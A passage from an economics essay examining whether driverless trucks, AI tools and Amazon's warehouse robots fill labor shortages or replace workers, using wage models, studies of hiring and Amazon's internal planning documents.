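Developers mostly plan to use transfer hubs. A local driver brings a loaded trailer to a yard near the highway, a driverless truck hauls it to a yard near the destination, and another local driver delivers it. The sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated in 2018 that this kind of automation put about 294,000 long-distance driving jobs at risk, about 211,000 of them at truckload carriers. The other 83,000 were at less-than-truckload and parcel companies, whose drivers already run between terminals on fixed routes.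 These steady jobs are among the easiest to automate, but companies have little trouble keeping them filled, so the claim that driverless trucks fill a shortage is weakest for these routes.

In 2022, Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav used a federal survey of shipments to measure hours of work instead of jobs. They found that transfer hubs could affect up to 94 percent of long-haul driving hours if driverless trucks could run in all weather, but only about 10 percent if the trucks ran only in the southern states where most developers were testing them. How fast jobs could disappear therefore depends heavily on weather and geography. Consultants at McKinsey expect 13 percent of heavy trucks on American roads to be self-driving by 2035, according to TribLive.

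Transfer hubs also create local work, but probably much less than they remove. On a hypothetical 600-mile trip with 540 miles of highway, a driver averaging 60 miles an hour spends nine hours on the highway, two on the 60 local miles, and two loading and unloading, for a total of 13 hours. With hubs, local drivers would do the four hours of local driving and loading plus perhaps one hour in the yards, so the trip would need five hours of labor. To keep total hours the same, carriers would have to move 2.6 times as much freight. If labor is 40 percent of the cost, hubs would lower the price by at most a quarter, before counting the cost of the technology. Some freight would move over from rail at that price, but demand for trucking depends mainly on how many goods people buy and factories make, so an increase that large seems very unlikely.

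The remaining hours would be closer to home, as Torc expects, which would be an improvement for many drivers. Those hours would also include all the time at the docks, so the jobs would be better only if employers paid for waiting.

In another arrangement, the driver stays aboard and sleeps while the truck handles the highway. Burks and colleagues model this as fewer drivers per truck. For the same amount of freight, carriers employ fewer drivers, pay them somewhat more, and work them harder, and turnover rises. In the model's formula, halving the number of drivers per truck doubles the quit rate that minimizes carriers' costs. Managers who see turnover as proof of a shortage could keep reporting a shortage while employing fewer people.

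### The freight slump and the license limits

If driverless trucks were mainly a response to missing drivers, we would expect interest in them to fade when drivers became plentiful. Between May 2020 and May 2022, the price of long-distance truckload hauling rose 60 percent and the carriers' workforce grew about 11 percent. Demand then fell, leaving too many trucks and drivers, and by August 2023 the price had dropped 24 percent. Carriers still ranked the driver shortage second among their concerns in a 2023 industry survey, perhaps because they were still replacing drivers who quit. The shortage did not drop out of the top ten until October 2025, according to FleetOwner's *Lawsuit crisis surges as economy continues to dominate trucking industry concerns* (2025).

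Aurora launched its first commercial service during the freight slump and lost $816 million in 2025 as it expanded. In the second quarter of 2026 it lost another $270 million on revenue of $2 million, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). By February 2026, after more than three years of weak freight, customers had already booked all of its trucks' capacity through the third quarter, although that capacity was small.

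This is evidence that carriers want the trucks for their lower cost as well as for hard-to-fill routes, though shortages may still matter. A driverless truck takes about a decade to develop, so investors look past a freight cycle of a few years, and many may expect drivers to be scarce by 2035. Several other developers failed in the early 2020s, but those years included both the worst scarcity of drivers and the start of the surplus, so the failures fit neither account well.

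Drivers then became scarcer again, partly because of a government decision. In September 2025 the Department of Transportation issued an emergency rule that limited commercial licenses for foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence ("non-domiciled" licenses) to holders of a few kinds of work visa. A federal appeals court suspended the rule in November, and the department issued a final version in February 2026. About 200,000 drivers held such licenses, roughly two and a half times ATA's estimated shortage. *Consolidation in Trucking* (Geurkink, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the licensing limits and immigration enforcement had disrupted the driver workforce and made freight prices volatile in some regions. FleetOwner's *Driver shortage reemerges as fleets face fewer than 20,000 build slots* reported renewed talk of a shortage, although fleets now had more trouble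 keeping drivers than recruiting them.

Unlike the gap ATA projected, this one comes from losing drivers already at work, and higher pay should close it within months. A driverless truck put to work before then fills a real vacancy, but it may also take a job that a person would soon have filled.

### Federal rules for driverless trucks

No federal rule requires a human in the cab when an automated system does the driving, but many rules were written on the assumption that someone is there. For example, the driver of a truck that stops on a highway must set out warning triangles. In December 2024 the federal trucking regulator refused to let Aurora use flashing beacons on the cab instead. It allowed them in October 2025 under a temporary waiver, a few weeks after the Transportation Department issued its emergency rule on foreign drivers.

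Congress had passed no national law on driverless trucks by June 2026, when ATA's president, Chris Spear, testified before a Senate subcommittee (Spear (2026), in *Statement of Chris Spear*). The states therefore decide whether such trucks may use their roads. Aurora can run driverless trucks from Fort Worth to Phoenix because Texas, New Mexico and Arizona allow it, but they can continue to the port of Los Angeles only if California allows it too.

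## Filling a vacancy or replacing a worker

A machine fills a vacancy if the job would have stayed empty without it, and replaces a worker if a person would otherwise have done the work for pay. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the machine. The answer can also change with time. A driverless truck may fill a vacancy at first but replace a worker later, if higher pay would eventually have attracted a driver.

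### Forms of replacement

Dismissal is the most visible form of replacement. Employers can also leave a post empty when its holder quits or retires, or never create a post that growth would otherwise have required. They can keep all their staff but give them fewer hours. They can also raise pay more slowly than they would have without AI, so that workers keep their jobs but miss some of the pay increase a shortage would have brought them. An employer that reports no layoffs because of AI may still have done any of these other things.

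An employer can shrink quickly without layoffs. If a fifth of a firm's staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, half are gone in about three years. A truckload carrier that loses 90 percent of its drivers a year could shrink that much within one year.

Counts of AI layoffs also depend on the reasons employers choose to give. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for that many cuts, an explanation that labor data do not support.

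Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people at 58 American companies that use its Claude models. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described somebody losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. About a third of the reductions in hiring came from posts that companies left empty after people resigned. Most came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would otherwise have needed. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cuts affected contractors first, especially those abroad. Contractors often do not appear in a company's own headcount.

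Anthropic interviewed its own customers and chose them for variety, so the proportions may not hold for American companies in general. Managers may also find it easier to admit to a hiring freeze than to dismissals. Still, so many described avoided hiring that it is probably not rare among them. Amazon's plans for its warehouses are the best-known example of avoided hiring.

When a company buys a machine instead of hiring a worker, that worker can still find a job if other employers nearby need the same kind of worker. The machine then eases the shortage even though the company that bought it had no trouble hiring. This argument for the claim is strong when a whole country is short of workers, but weak when many employers cut back on the same kind of hiring at once.

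### The same machine at two employers

In the invented town from the discussion of shortages, an employer has 60 workers at $35 an hour and 30 vacancies. To attract L workers, it has to pay 20 + 0.25L dollars an hour, and the last worker hired adds 80 − 0.5L dollars an hour to its output. Suppose it can now use a machine that does one worker's job for $40 an hour. That is more than a worker's wage, so the machine doesn't appear to threaten anyone's job.

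Suppose first that the employer sets the wage itself. To attract one more worker, it must raise everyone's pay, so an extra worker costs it 20 + 0.5L dollars an hour, or about $50 when it has 60. A machine costs $40 and doesn't raise anyone's pay. The employer therefore replaces workers with machines until an extra worker also costs $40, which happens at 40 workers. It can keep those 40 by paying $30 an hour. It adds machines as long as one more brings in at least $40, which gives it 40 machines alongside the 40 workers. Its surplus rises from $1,800 an hour to $2,000. Twenty people lose their jobs, and the other 40 earn $5 an hour less.

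The employer can get there without dismissing anyone. Twenty workers leave if it pays $30 an hour, because they have better things to do at that wage. (Few employers cut pay outright, but letting pay lag behind prices for some years has much the same effect.) The employer can also keep complaining of a labor shortage. At $30 it would like 100 workers but only 40 come, so by the usual definition the shortage has doubled from 30 to 60.

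Now suppose that a regulation fixes the wage at $35. Each worker then costs the employer exactly $35, less than a machine, so it keeps all 60. Nobody else will work for that wage, so the employer adds 20 machines to reach the same total of 80. The machines fill 20 of the vacancies. The work of the other ten is worth less than $40 an hour, so it doesn't get done. Nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut.

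Both employers had 30 vacancies, and both bought the same machine. The employer with the fixed wage could do nothing to attract more people. The employer that set its own wage could have hired 20 more by paying another $5 an hour, but had decided that they were not worth it. Japanese nursing homes, which depend on government-set fees, are closer to the employer with the fixed wage.

Even when the wage is fixed, machines that fill vacancies may be replacing workers, because whoever fixed the wage could have raised it. If 30 empty posts would have persuaded the government to raise the wage to $40, 80 people would have had jobs instead of 60, so the machines have taken 20 jobs. The government has a reason to prefer the machines, because raising the wage would add $1,100 an hour to the wage bill, while 20 machines cost $800. The $300 difference is the raise that the existing 60 workers would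 have received.

Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023), in *Monopsony and Automation*, work out the general case. Employers with more power over wages automate more, up to the limit of what machines can do. Whether better machines eliminate more jobs where employers are powerful or where they are not depends on what currently limits automation. If employers with little power already automate everything they can, new machines may eliminate more jobs where workers have many employers to choose from. If those employers automate less than they could because workers are cheap enough, while powerful employers are waiting for machines that can do more, new machines eliminate more jobs where employers are powerful.

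The American data fit the latter case. Areas more exposed to industrial robots lost considerably more jobs and pay where a few employers did most of the hiring, though such concentration is only a rough measure of power over wages. Rubens (2022), in *Labor-Market Power, Deadweight Loss, and Technology Adoption*, similarly concludes that more employer power would have led to substantially more mechanical cutting in Illinois coal mines in the late nineteenth century.

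### A simulation with no layoffs

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Its settings are invented, so its numbers are not evidence about any real economy. The model has 300 people and 25 firms, and each firm starts with eight positions. People occasionally come across an opening, while AI applicants read every advertisement and apply to five firms in each period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and choose the person if the costs are equal. They replace a person with an AI system only if the saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of the dismissal.

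When an AI worker costs 70 percent of the human wage, firms dismiss about 22 people in a typical run, most of whom find work again, and unemployment ends up 4.1 percentage points higher than without AI. When an AI worker costs as much as a person, firms save nothing by dismissing people, so they dismiss nobody, but unemployment rises by 9.2 points, more than at any lower price Fofanah tried. All of this increase comes from hiring, because people leave their jobs for ordinary reasons and firms choose AI applicants for many of the openings. Firms also expand to 312 positions when AI is cheap, and hire people for some of the new ones, but expand only to 277 when AI costs as much as a person.

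The result hardly changes if AI systems apply to only one firm per period, because they still keep applying and don't turn down jobs to wait for better pay. How strongly sales respond to lower prices makes a larger difference. When AI costs 70 percent of the wage, the rise in unemployment ranges from 7.2 percentage points if sales respond weakly to almost nothing if they respond strongly, as in the example of the accountants.

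Wages in the model are fixed, so people cannot win jobs back by accepting less, and employers cannot attract staff by offering more. The model also starts with 300 people for 200 positions, so there is no labor shortage, and it cannot show what AI does for an employer who finds no applicants. It does prove that many jobs can be lost without any layoffs.

### Why studies of automation disagree

Employers that adopt a new technology differ from those that do not. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no large-scale fall in headcount at big American companies, but in the technology sector the deepest adopters of AI were mainly the larger firms. Their headcounts don't show how fast they would have grown without it. *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) finds that Dutch firms that automated added jobs faster than other firms, yet their job growth slowed markedly around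 the time they automated. Automation therefore appears to create jobs when adopters are compared with other firms, but to slow hiring when they are compared with their own past.

Raymond and Dillon (2026) got around this problem in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, at 5,414 large firms. Early adopters had been hiring more people even before Copilot existed, so simply comparing them with other firms would have made its effect on hiring look too favorable. Comparing hiring before and after adoption would have made the effect look too unfavorable, because monthly hiring also fell at firms that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7 percent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024.

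All the firms already used GitHub's platform for storing code and reviewed their contracts on schedules set before Copilot came out. A firm was more likely to buy Copilot when a review came up, and the review date was unrelated to its need for staff. Economists call such an outside influence on adoption an instrumental variable. A year after their review, firms hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers per month than firms still waiting for theirs. The reviews led only some firms to adopt Copilot, so the effect on those firms must be larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate it at 29 percent fewer technical hires per quarter. The reviews did not affect hiring before Copilot's launch or the hiring of accountants after it.

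The number of people leaving did not change. The average firm went from hiring about 55 technical workers a quarter to hiring 39, a drop too small to show up within a year in the headcount of a workforce of 8,000. The firms also advertised fewer technical jobs, and the remaining advertisements stayed up as long as before. If Copilot had mainly done work that firms could not find programmers to do, one would expect the jobs that were hardest to fill to disappear and the average time to fill a job to shorten. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and would presumably have preferred a different result.

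A company can also change whom it hires without the change showing in its headcount. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic has hired a smaller share of junior technical staff as its AI agents have taken on more work.

A firm that automates may also take customers from its rivals. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found that 598 of 55,390 French firms adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, and that these firms grew at their competitors' expense. Hours worked at the adopters rose by 10.9 percent, according to MIT News, but a 20-percentage-point rise in an industry's robot use was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in its employment.

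A study confined to one industry can overstate total job losses. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) recounts that each additional robot in Germany displaced about two manufacturing jobs, but total local employment did not fall because service firms hired more. Much of the adjustment came from fewer young people entering manufacturing. The survey also cites research in which cheaper robots raised employment in the industries that used them.

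Gains for new hires can also hide losses for existing employees. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) tracked Dutch firms and their employees from 2009 to 2020. Total hours rose by 4.3 percent at firms that adopted robots, but existing employees worked about 2 percent fewer hours, so the growth came from new hires. Pay fell by about 5 percent for blue-collar workers in routine jobs and rose by more than 3 percent for everyone else. When the economists followed the same people over time, the loss shrank to about 1 percent and the gain to about 1.5 percent. The first estimate of the gain was larger partly because adopting firms already employed better-paid people in the jobs that robots cannot do.

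The study found no clear effect on whether existing workers kept their jobs. Dutch law makes dismissal difficult, so the law may explain this result more than the robots do. *What happens to workers at firms that automate?*, by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, looked at all kinds of automation in the Netherlands and found that existing workers became more likely to leave. Over five years they lost 9 percent of one year's earnings, mostly because they worked fewer days.

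### Data that would test the claim

In March 2026 senators asked the government to expand its monthly survey of job vacancies to cover the occupations and wages of people who are hired and people who leave, and the number of hires, job advertisements and layoffs that stem from AI, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bill by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would make listed companies and federal agencies report every quarter their layoffs due to AI and the recently occupied posts that they decided not to refill. The bill doesn't require them to report shorter hours, slower wage growth or posts that they never created, though the Labor Department could ask for more. Companies would still have to guess what they would have done without AI, so their reports would need a comparison with similar employers.

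| What to measure | Supports the claim that machines fill shortages | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay before the machine arrived | Rising faster than in similar jobs, or held down by a rule | Flat, though the employer was free to raise it |
| Time to fill a post | Long before the machine, shorter afterwards | Unchanged, with fewer posts advertised |
| Hiring | The same as at similar employers without the machine | Lower than at those employers |
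| Hours and pay of existing staff | Keep up with similar workers elsewhere | Fall behind |
| Jobs at rivals and in other local industries | Steady or rising | Falling, even if the adopter grows |

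## Warehouse robots and hiring that never happens

Amazon is the second-largest private employer in the United States and uses more than a million robots worldwide. There is also an unusual amount of evidence about why it automates. In 2021 some of its staff warned that its American warehouses could run out of people to hire. In 2024 executives told the board that robots could let the company keep growing for years without adding American staff. Reporters obtained documents from both episodes, which help show whether Amazon used robots to do work it couldn't find people for or to avoid paying people it could have hired.

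### What the robots do

Picking, or collecting the items for each order, is the most expensive work in a warehouse. It accounts for up to 55 percent of operating costs and up to 60 percent of labor, according to *Dynamic AGV Task Allocation in Intelligent Warehouses* (2023). In a traditional warehouse, pickers spend much of their time walking between shelves. In 2012 Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva, whose robots carry towers of products to a worker who stays in one place. Dave Clark, then Amazon's head of operations, said in 2014 that the company had automated "the walking element", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers* (2014). The time to process an order had fallen from well over an hour to as little as 13 minutes.

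Most of Amazon's robots still carry shelves. Others, such as Proteus, which Amazon unveiled in 2022, carry packages. Proteus moves carts and steers around people, so it does not need a caged-off area (Mui, 2022, *The Amazon robots are here*).

Grasping single items is harder to automate because a robot has to work out how to hold each object without dropping it, which people do easily, according to *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024). Robin, an arm that Amazon began testing in 2021, lifts envelopes and boxes off a conveyor belt with eight suction cups. Over more than a million lifts, it succeeded 93.73 percent of the time with machine learning and 92.28 percent with the best conventional program, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), a summary of a BBC report. Even with machine learning,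 it failed about once in 16 tries. A newer arm, Vulcan, senses contact with objects and handles goods on the top and bottom shelves, where workers would have to climb or crouch. Amazon started using Vulcan in Spokane and Hamburg in 2025 and expects to expand its use in 2027. The company plans to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026.

Amazon's most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, opened in 2024 with eight robot systems, Fortune (2024) reported. People there barely touch an item once it is packaged, so most of the remaining manual work comes earlier. At another highly automated site, in Tracy, California, hundreds of robots move goods and sort packages while staff spend more time on monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting, according to Stenlund's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (2026).

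Amazon's delivery stations, the last stop before a package reaches the customer, are still mostly manual. According to GeekWire, workers there often sort parcels by hand and load them into bags for the drivers.

### The memo about running out of people

In June 2022 the news site Recode published parts of an internal Amazon study from mid-2021. Del Rey's *Leaked Amazon memo warns the company is running out of people* reports that the researchers predicted Amazon would "deplete the available labor supply in the US network by 2024" if it continued business as usual. They expected it to exhaust the supply around Phoenix by the end of 2021 and in the Inland Empire, a warehouse region east of Los Angeles, by the end of 2022. They estimated the supply from factors such as household income and distance to Amazon's buildings, rather than counting all adults.

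An Amazon spokesman replied that staff write many draft documents to test assumptions and scenarios, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon Could Run Out Of Workers In Next Two Years* (2022). The national forecast did not come true, since Amazon has kept hiring on a large scale. But the researchers' models were 94 percent accurate in predicting which areas would be badly understaffed before the Prime Day sale of June 2021, so the local shortages were probably real.

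Workers were scarce partly because so many left. Amazon's annual turnover was 123 percent in 2019 and 159 percent in 2020, compared with 46 and 59 percent across American transportation and warehousing. In Phoenix it reached 205 percent. Amazon surveyed 31,000 people who had left, and those who soon joined another employer rated Amazon significantly worse on the demands of the work, the length and timing of shifts, and how well the job suited their skills. Yet nearly 90 percent of new workers had said they wanted to stay at least six months.

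Amazon also dismissed people it might have kept. Jose Pagan, who worked at a delivery hub in the Bronx, said he lost his job after missing 20 hours because of an infected tooth, although he had a doctor's note. A personnel manager advised him to apply again in three months. In Phoenix, where workers were scarcest, a former manager said it had become almost impossible to get fired.

Competition pushed up pay as well. In late 2021 Amazon raised average starting pay above $18 an hour and offered hiring bonuses of up to $3,000 in some places, while Walmart offered some experienced warehouse workers as much as $25. This looks like the slow-adjustment shortage that Arrow and Capron described, in which pay rises but lags behind demand.

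The researchers estimated what several remedies would achieve:

| Remedy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Raise the hourly minimum by $1.50 | Three more years before workers run out |
| Bring turnover back to its 2019 level | Three more years |
| Raise productivity 25 percent by the end of 2024 through automation alone | A slight delay |
| Give each worker 10 percent more hours | 118,000 fewer people to hire |

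Workers averaged only a little over 27 hours a week in 2020, so longer hours were possible for at least some of them.

The researchers also estimated that each extra dollar on the minimum would enlarge the pool of potential workers by 7 percent. A dollar was about 5.6 percent of an $18 wage, so 1 percent more pay would attract about 1.3 percent more people. That is toward the low end of estimates for other firms, so Amazon seems to have had considerable power over wages. The comparison is rough, because higher pay would also persuade more existing staff to stay.

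A $1.50 hourly raise for a million people working 27 hours a week would cost about $2.1 billion a year, before any savings on recruiting and training. No regulation or public budget kept Amazon from paying for the raise.

### The plan to hire fewer people

*Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* reproduces an October 2025 New York Times article about a second set of documents. Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, which would save about 30 cents on each item. In 2024, executives had told the board that they hoped to avoid adding to the company's American workforce in the coming years, although they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. That would mean avoiding more than 600,000 hires. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75 percent of operations.

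These numbers are forecasts of avoided hiring rather than dismissals, but headlines described them as jobs that robots would "replace", as in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025).

The plans for single sites are more informative because staff estimated how many workers each site would need without the machines. They estimated that Shreveport, with a thousand robots, employed a quarter fewer people in 2024 than it would have without automation. For 2026, Amazon expected it to employ about half as many as it would without automation. The company planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. Most economic research on robots and jobs deals with factories, so these estimates are among the best available evidence on warehouses. But they come from a team that wanted its budget approved, so they may overstate the savings.

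Amazon's Stone Mountain warehouse, near Atlanta, had about 4,000 workers. Amazon projected that after its conversion the warehouse would handle 10 percent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people. Each item would then take about 36 percent less labor, and the site would have to handle 57 percent more items than before to keep all 4,000 workers busy. Amazon planned no layoffs there. It expected to shrink the workforce as people left and to rely more on temporary workers.

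Amazon's reasons in 2024 and 2025 were mainly financial. The robotics team had cut the cost of its plan to less than $10 billion and expected it to save $12.6 billion between 2025 and 2027. In Central Florida Public Media's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025), Times reporter Karen Weise attributed the plan to the huge cost of paying so many people. The board pressed the team to do more with less.

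Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete. Its spokeswoman, Kelly Nantel, wrote that they "appear to reflect the perspective of just one team", according to Gizmodo, and pointed to the 250,000 people Amazon planned to hire for the holidays. Udit Madan, its head of worldwide operations, argued that Amazon had long used savings from automation to create other jobs, most recently by opening delivery depots in rural areas. This is the productivity effect, which may well be real. But the documents forecast a flat American workforce while sales doubled, so the team did not expect the new jobs to outnumber the avoided ones.

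Amazon also argued in an interview with Fortune (2025) that more robots let a warehouse handle more orders, which creates more errors for people to fix and more machines for them to maintain. A highly robotic warehouse could therefore still employ a thousand people or more. Amazon's Shreveport warehouse already had 2,000 employees in 2025. More than 160 of them were robotics technicians, who earned at least $24.45 an hour, while regular workers started at $19.50. Amazon promised that Shreveport would have 2,500 employees once fully ramped up, but if the same work would take twice as many people without the robots, Amazon has avoided hiring another 2,500.

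### Headcount since the documents

Amazon (2026) had 1,595,000 employees in June 2026, 3 percent more than a year earlier, while the number of items it sold that quarter rose 17 percent. Amazon held Prime Day earlier in 2026 than in 2025, which inflated that quarter's growth in items, so the first quarter is a better comparison. In the first quarter, items sold rose 15 percent over the year and headcount rose 1 percent, from 1,560,000 to 1,575,000. If headcount had also risen 15 percent, Amazon would have had almost 220,000 more employees.

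Robots cannot account for all of that difference. Amazon's headcount is worldwide and includes office staff, whose numbers Amazon was also cutting. It excludes temporary workers and contractors, such as the drivers who deliver many of its packages. Still, the automation team had planned for Amazon to grow fast while hiring slowly.

Amazon has announced its largest holiday recruitment ever, more than 300,000 people in the United States, 20 percent more than in 2025. *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires* (Bishop, 2026) reports that, starting on January 1, seasonal employees who work at least 30 hours a week will get health care from their first day. The improved benefits suggest that Amazon still has to compete for staff. But a company that expects to find 300,000 people for one season is hardly running out of workers, and temporary jobs do not make up for permanent ones.

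### Injuries and the pace of work

If robots made warehouse work safer and easier, they could also reduce the turnover that made workers scarce, but the evidence on injuries is mixed. An April 2025 study in ILR Review found that severe injuries were 40 percent less common in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but minor injuries linked to repetitive movement were 77 percent more common, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), which summarizes a report by Ars Technica. In Reddit posts the researchers read, workers at robotic sites described the job as less tiring physically but more tiring mentally, because it was faster and more repetitive.

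The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, reported in 2021 and 2022 that injury rates were higher at robotic warehouses, based on Amazon's reports to the government for 2017 to 2020. This is consistent with the journal's findings, because the total injury rate can rise even as severe injuries become rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traditional warehouse has three severe and three minor injuries for every 100 workers. With 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more minor ones, a robotic warehouse would have 1.8 severe and 5.3 minor injuries, for a total of 7.1 instead of 6.

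Amazon calls the unions' findings flawed and outdated. It says its worldwide rate of recorded incidents has fallen 43 percent since 2019, and its rate of injuries that cause lost working time has fallen 70 percent. These figures cover all its sites, so they do not isolate the effect of the robots. Robotic and traditional warehouses may also handle different goods, which makes comparisons between them uncertain.

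Research on factories is also mixed. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reviews studies that found robots reduced work injuries in the United States and Germany and injury claims in South Korea, but increased sick leave in Norwegian manufacturing.

The higher pace and repetitive strain could well drive some people to quit. If so, robots make warehouses harder to staff by adding to turnover, while their speed reduces the number of people needed. The published figures do not compare turnover at robotic and traditional sites, though Amazon presumably has the data.

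### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, so in principle they can work in buildings designed for people. That would suit older warehouses, which are expensive to rebuild. Agility Robotics, which makes a two-legged robot called Digit, listed its shares in November 2026. Customers including Amazon, the logistics company GXO and Toyota's Canadian factories have committed to orders worth more than $300 million over several years, according to Alexander (2026), in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*. Tesla says it has begun producing its humanoid, Optimus, on a former car assembly line in Fremont, California.

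These are orders and production starts, which don't measure how much work the robots do or how often people have to help them. If a humanoid cost $150,000 including several years of service, which is only a guess, Agility's orders would pay for about 2,000 of them. Amazon alone has more than a million robots, most of them on wheels. Alexander concludes that humanoids are "mostly still performing" and that the automation now reducing payrolls consists of wheeled machines, robot arms and software. This is the situation in late 2026, and it could change quickly if general-purpose AI models learn to control robots well.

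Even Amazon, which has far more experience with robots than most companies, drops some of the systems it announces. In October 2025 it presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robot arms. By February 2026 it had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations, according to a note added to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), though it said it would keep using the underlying technology.

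### Was it growth or turnover?

Amazon's best defense is how fast it grew. Its American workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, to almost 1.2 million, and its automation plans became more urgent after its pandemic hiring spree. Raising pay in 2021 would have drawn many workers away from Walmart, Target and other employers that were also short of staff. In places like Phoenix, robots that let Amazon ship more packages with the same people probably relieved a real shortage.

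But growth explains less of the hiring problem than turnover does. Amazon added about 800,000 American workers over those seven years. Even if it had added them all in two years, that would be 400,000 a year. With a million workers and turnover of 123 percent, it had to hire 1.23 million people a year just to stay the same size. At the industry's turnover rate of 46 percent, it would have needed 460,000 hires a year to replace leavers and 400,000 to grow, a total of 860,000, which is still fewer than it needed to stay the same size at its own turnover rate.

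The same arithmetic applies to the 600,000 people Amazon hopes not to hire by 2033. If turnover fell from 123 to 82 percent, the number of recruits that now maintains a workforce of 1.2 million would maintain one of 1.8 million. Amazon's current turnover may be lower than in 2019, which would leave less room for improvement. Lowering turnover would also cost money, because Amazon would probably have to slow the pace of work, offer better shifts or pay more. Its managers chose robots partly because they expected them to save more than they cost.

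The timing also counts against a labor shortage as Amazon's main reason for automating. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012, when American unemployment was about 8 percent. Its directors pressed for more automation in March 2024, when vacancies had been falling for more than a year. In 2025 a 28-year-old man who lived near the Stone Mountain warehouse told the Times that he had not seen a job listing there for five months, despite using a tool that refreshed Amazon's hiring page every ten seconds. One applicant proves little about a local labor market, but Amazon was converting that warehouse while at least some people wanted to work there.

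If a lack of workers had determined where the robots went, Amazon would probably have started with its delivery stations, which have to be close to customers and so can't be moved to areas with more available workers, as many fulfillment centers can. The stations came last, perhaps because loading a van in the right order is hard for machines. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon eyes 'fully automated' delivery stations*, reports that Amazon is now planning "fully automated" stations under the name Project Tetromino, possibly with storage trays from the startup Boxbot that put packages in sequence.

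## Why scarce labor leads to automation, and when wages still rise

Amazon automated both when workers were scarce and when they were plentiful, but across countries, employers do seem to automate more where labor is scarce. Economists call this induced automation. The theory behind it explains why robots spread fastest in aging countries, and under some conditions it supports Andreessen's prediction that the remaining workers will earn more.

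### An old question

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when labor becomes more expensive, people look for inventions that use less of it. In 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk used this idea to explain why nineteenth-century America, which was short of workers, made faster technical progress than Britain. Robert Allen has argued that high wages are a main reason the Industrial Revolution began in Britain.

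Scarce labor could also discourage invention, because an inventor whose machine makes workers more productive earns more when there are more workers to use it. San (2020), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, sets out both possibilities in two small models. In the model where machines make workers more productive, the inventor's profit is proportional to L^(β/(1−α)), where L is the number of workers and β and α measure how much labor and machines, respectively, contribute to output. If β is 0.6 and α is 0.3, losing a third of the workers cuts the inventor's profit by about 29 percent.

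Employers won't pay more for a machine that takes over a worker's task than they would pay the worker. If the machine costs its maker $30 an hour to supply, the maker can earn at most $5 an hour on it when the wage is $35, and $15 when the wage is $45. The maker's profit therefore doubles at the higher wage even if it sells a third fewer machines.

In a 2010 paper, "When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?", Acemoglu concludes that the answer depends on the kind of technology. Scarcity encourages inventions that replace workers, such as San's example of a tomato harvester, and discourages inventions that make workers more productive, such as a better fertilizer.

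### When a firm automates

*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) applies this reasoning to aging countries. In its model, people aged 21 to 55 (the "middle-aged") do manual production work, and older people do service and support work. Production consists of many tasks. Machines can do a share θ of them, and only people can do the rest.

A worker who earns W an hour and completes A units of a task in that hour costs the firm W/A per unit. A machine does one unit for a price P. The firm automates the tasks that machines can do if W/A is higher than P. The saving is

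π = [1 − (A × P / W)^(1−ζ)] / (1 − ζ)

where ζ measures how easily the firm can make up for less of one task with more of another. If ζ is zero, the formula gives the ordinary percentage saving.

Consider a machine that costs $30 and a worker who is exactly as productive (A = 1), with ζ = 0.5. At a wage of $35, the ratio of machine price to wage is 0.857, its square root is 0.926, and the saving π is (1 − 0.926) / 0.5, or about 15 percent. At a wage of $45, the ratio is 0.667, its square root is 0.816, and π is about 37 percent. A 29 percent higher wage therefore makes the saving about two and a half times as large. At a wage below $30, firms would not use the machine.

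Labor scarcity therefore makes existing machines worth buying and gives their makers a reason to invent new ones, which raises θ.

### Small savings and large savings

The displacement effect lowers the wage of production workers, and the productivity effect raises it. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that the displacement effect wins if the saving π is below some threshold. In a version of the model with a single industry, the threshold for the first tasks that firms automate works out to

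(1 − α) / [α + (1 − α)(1 − ζ)]

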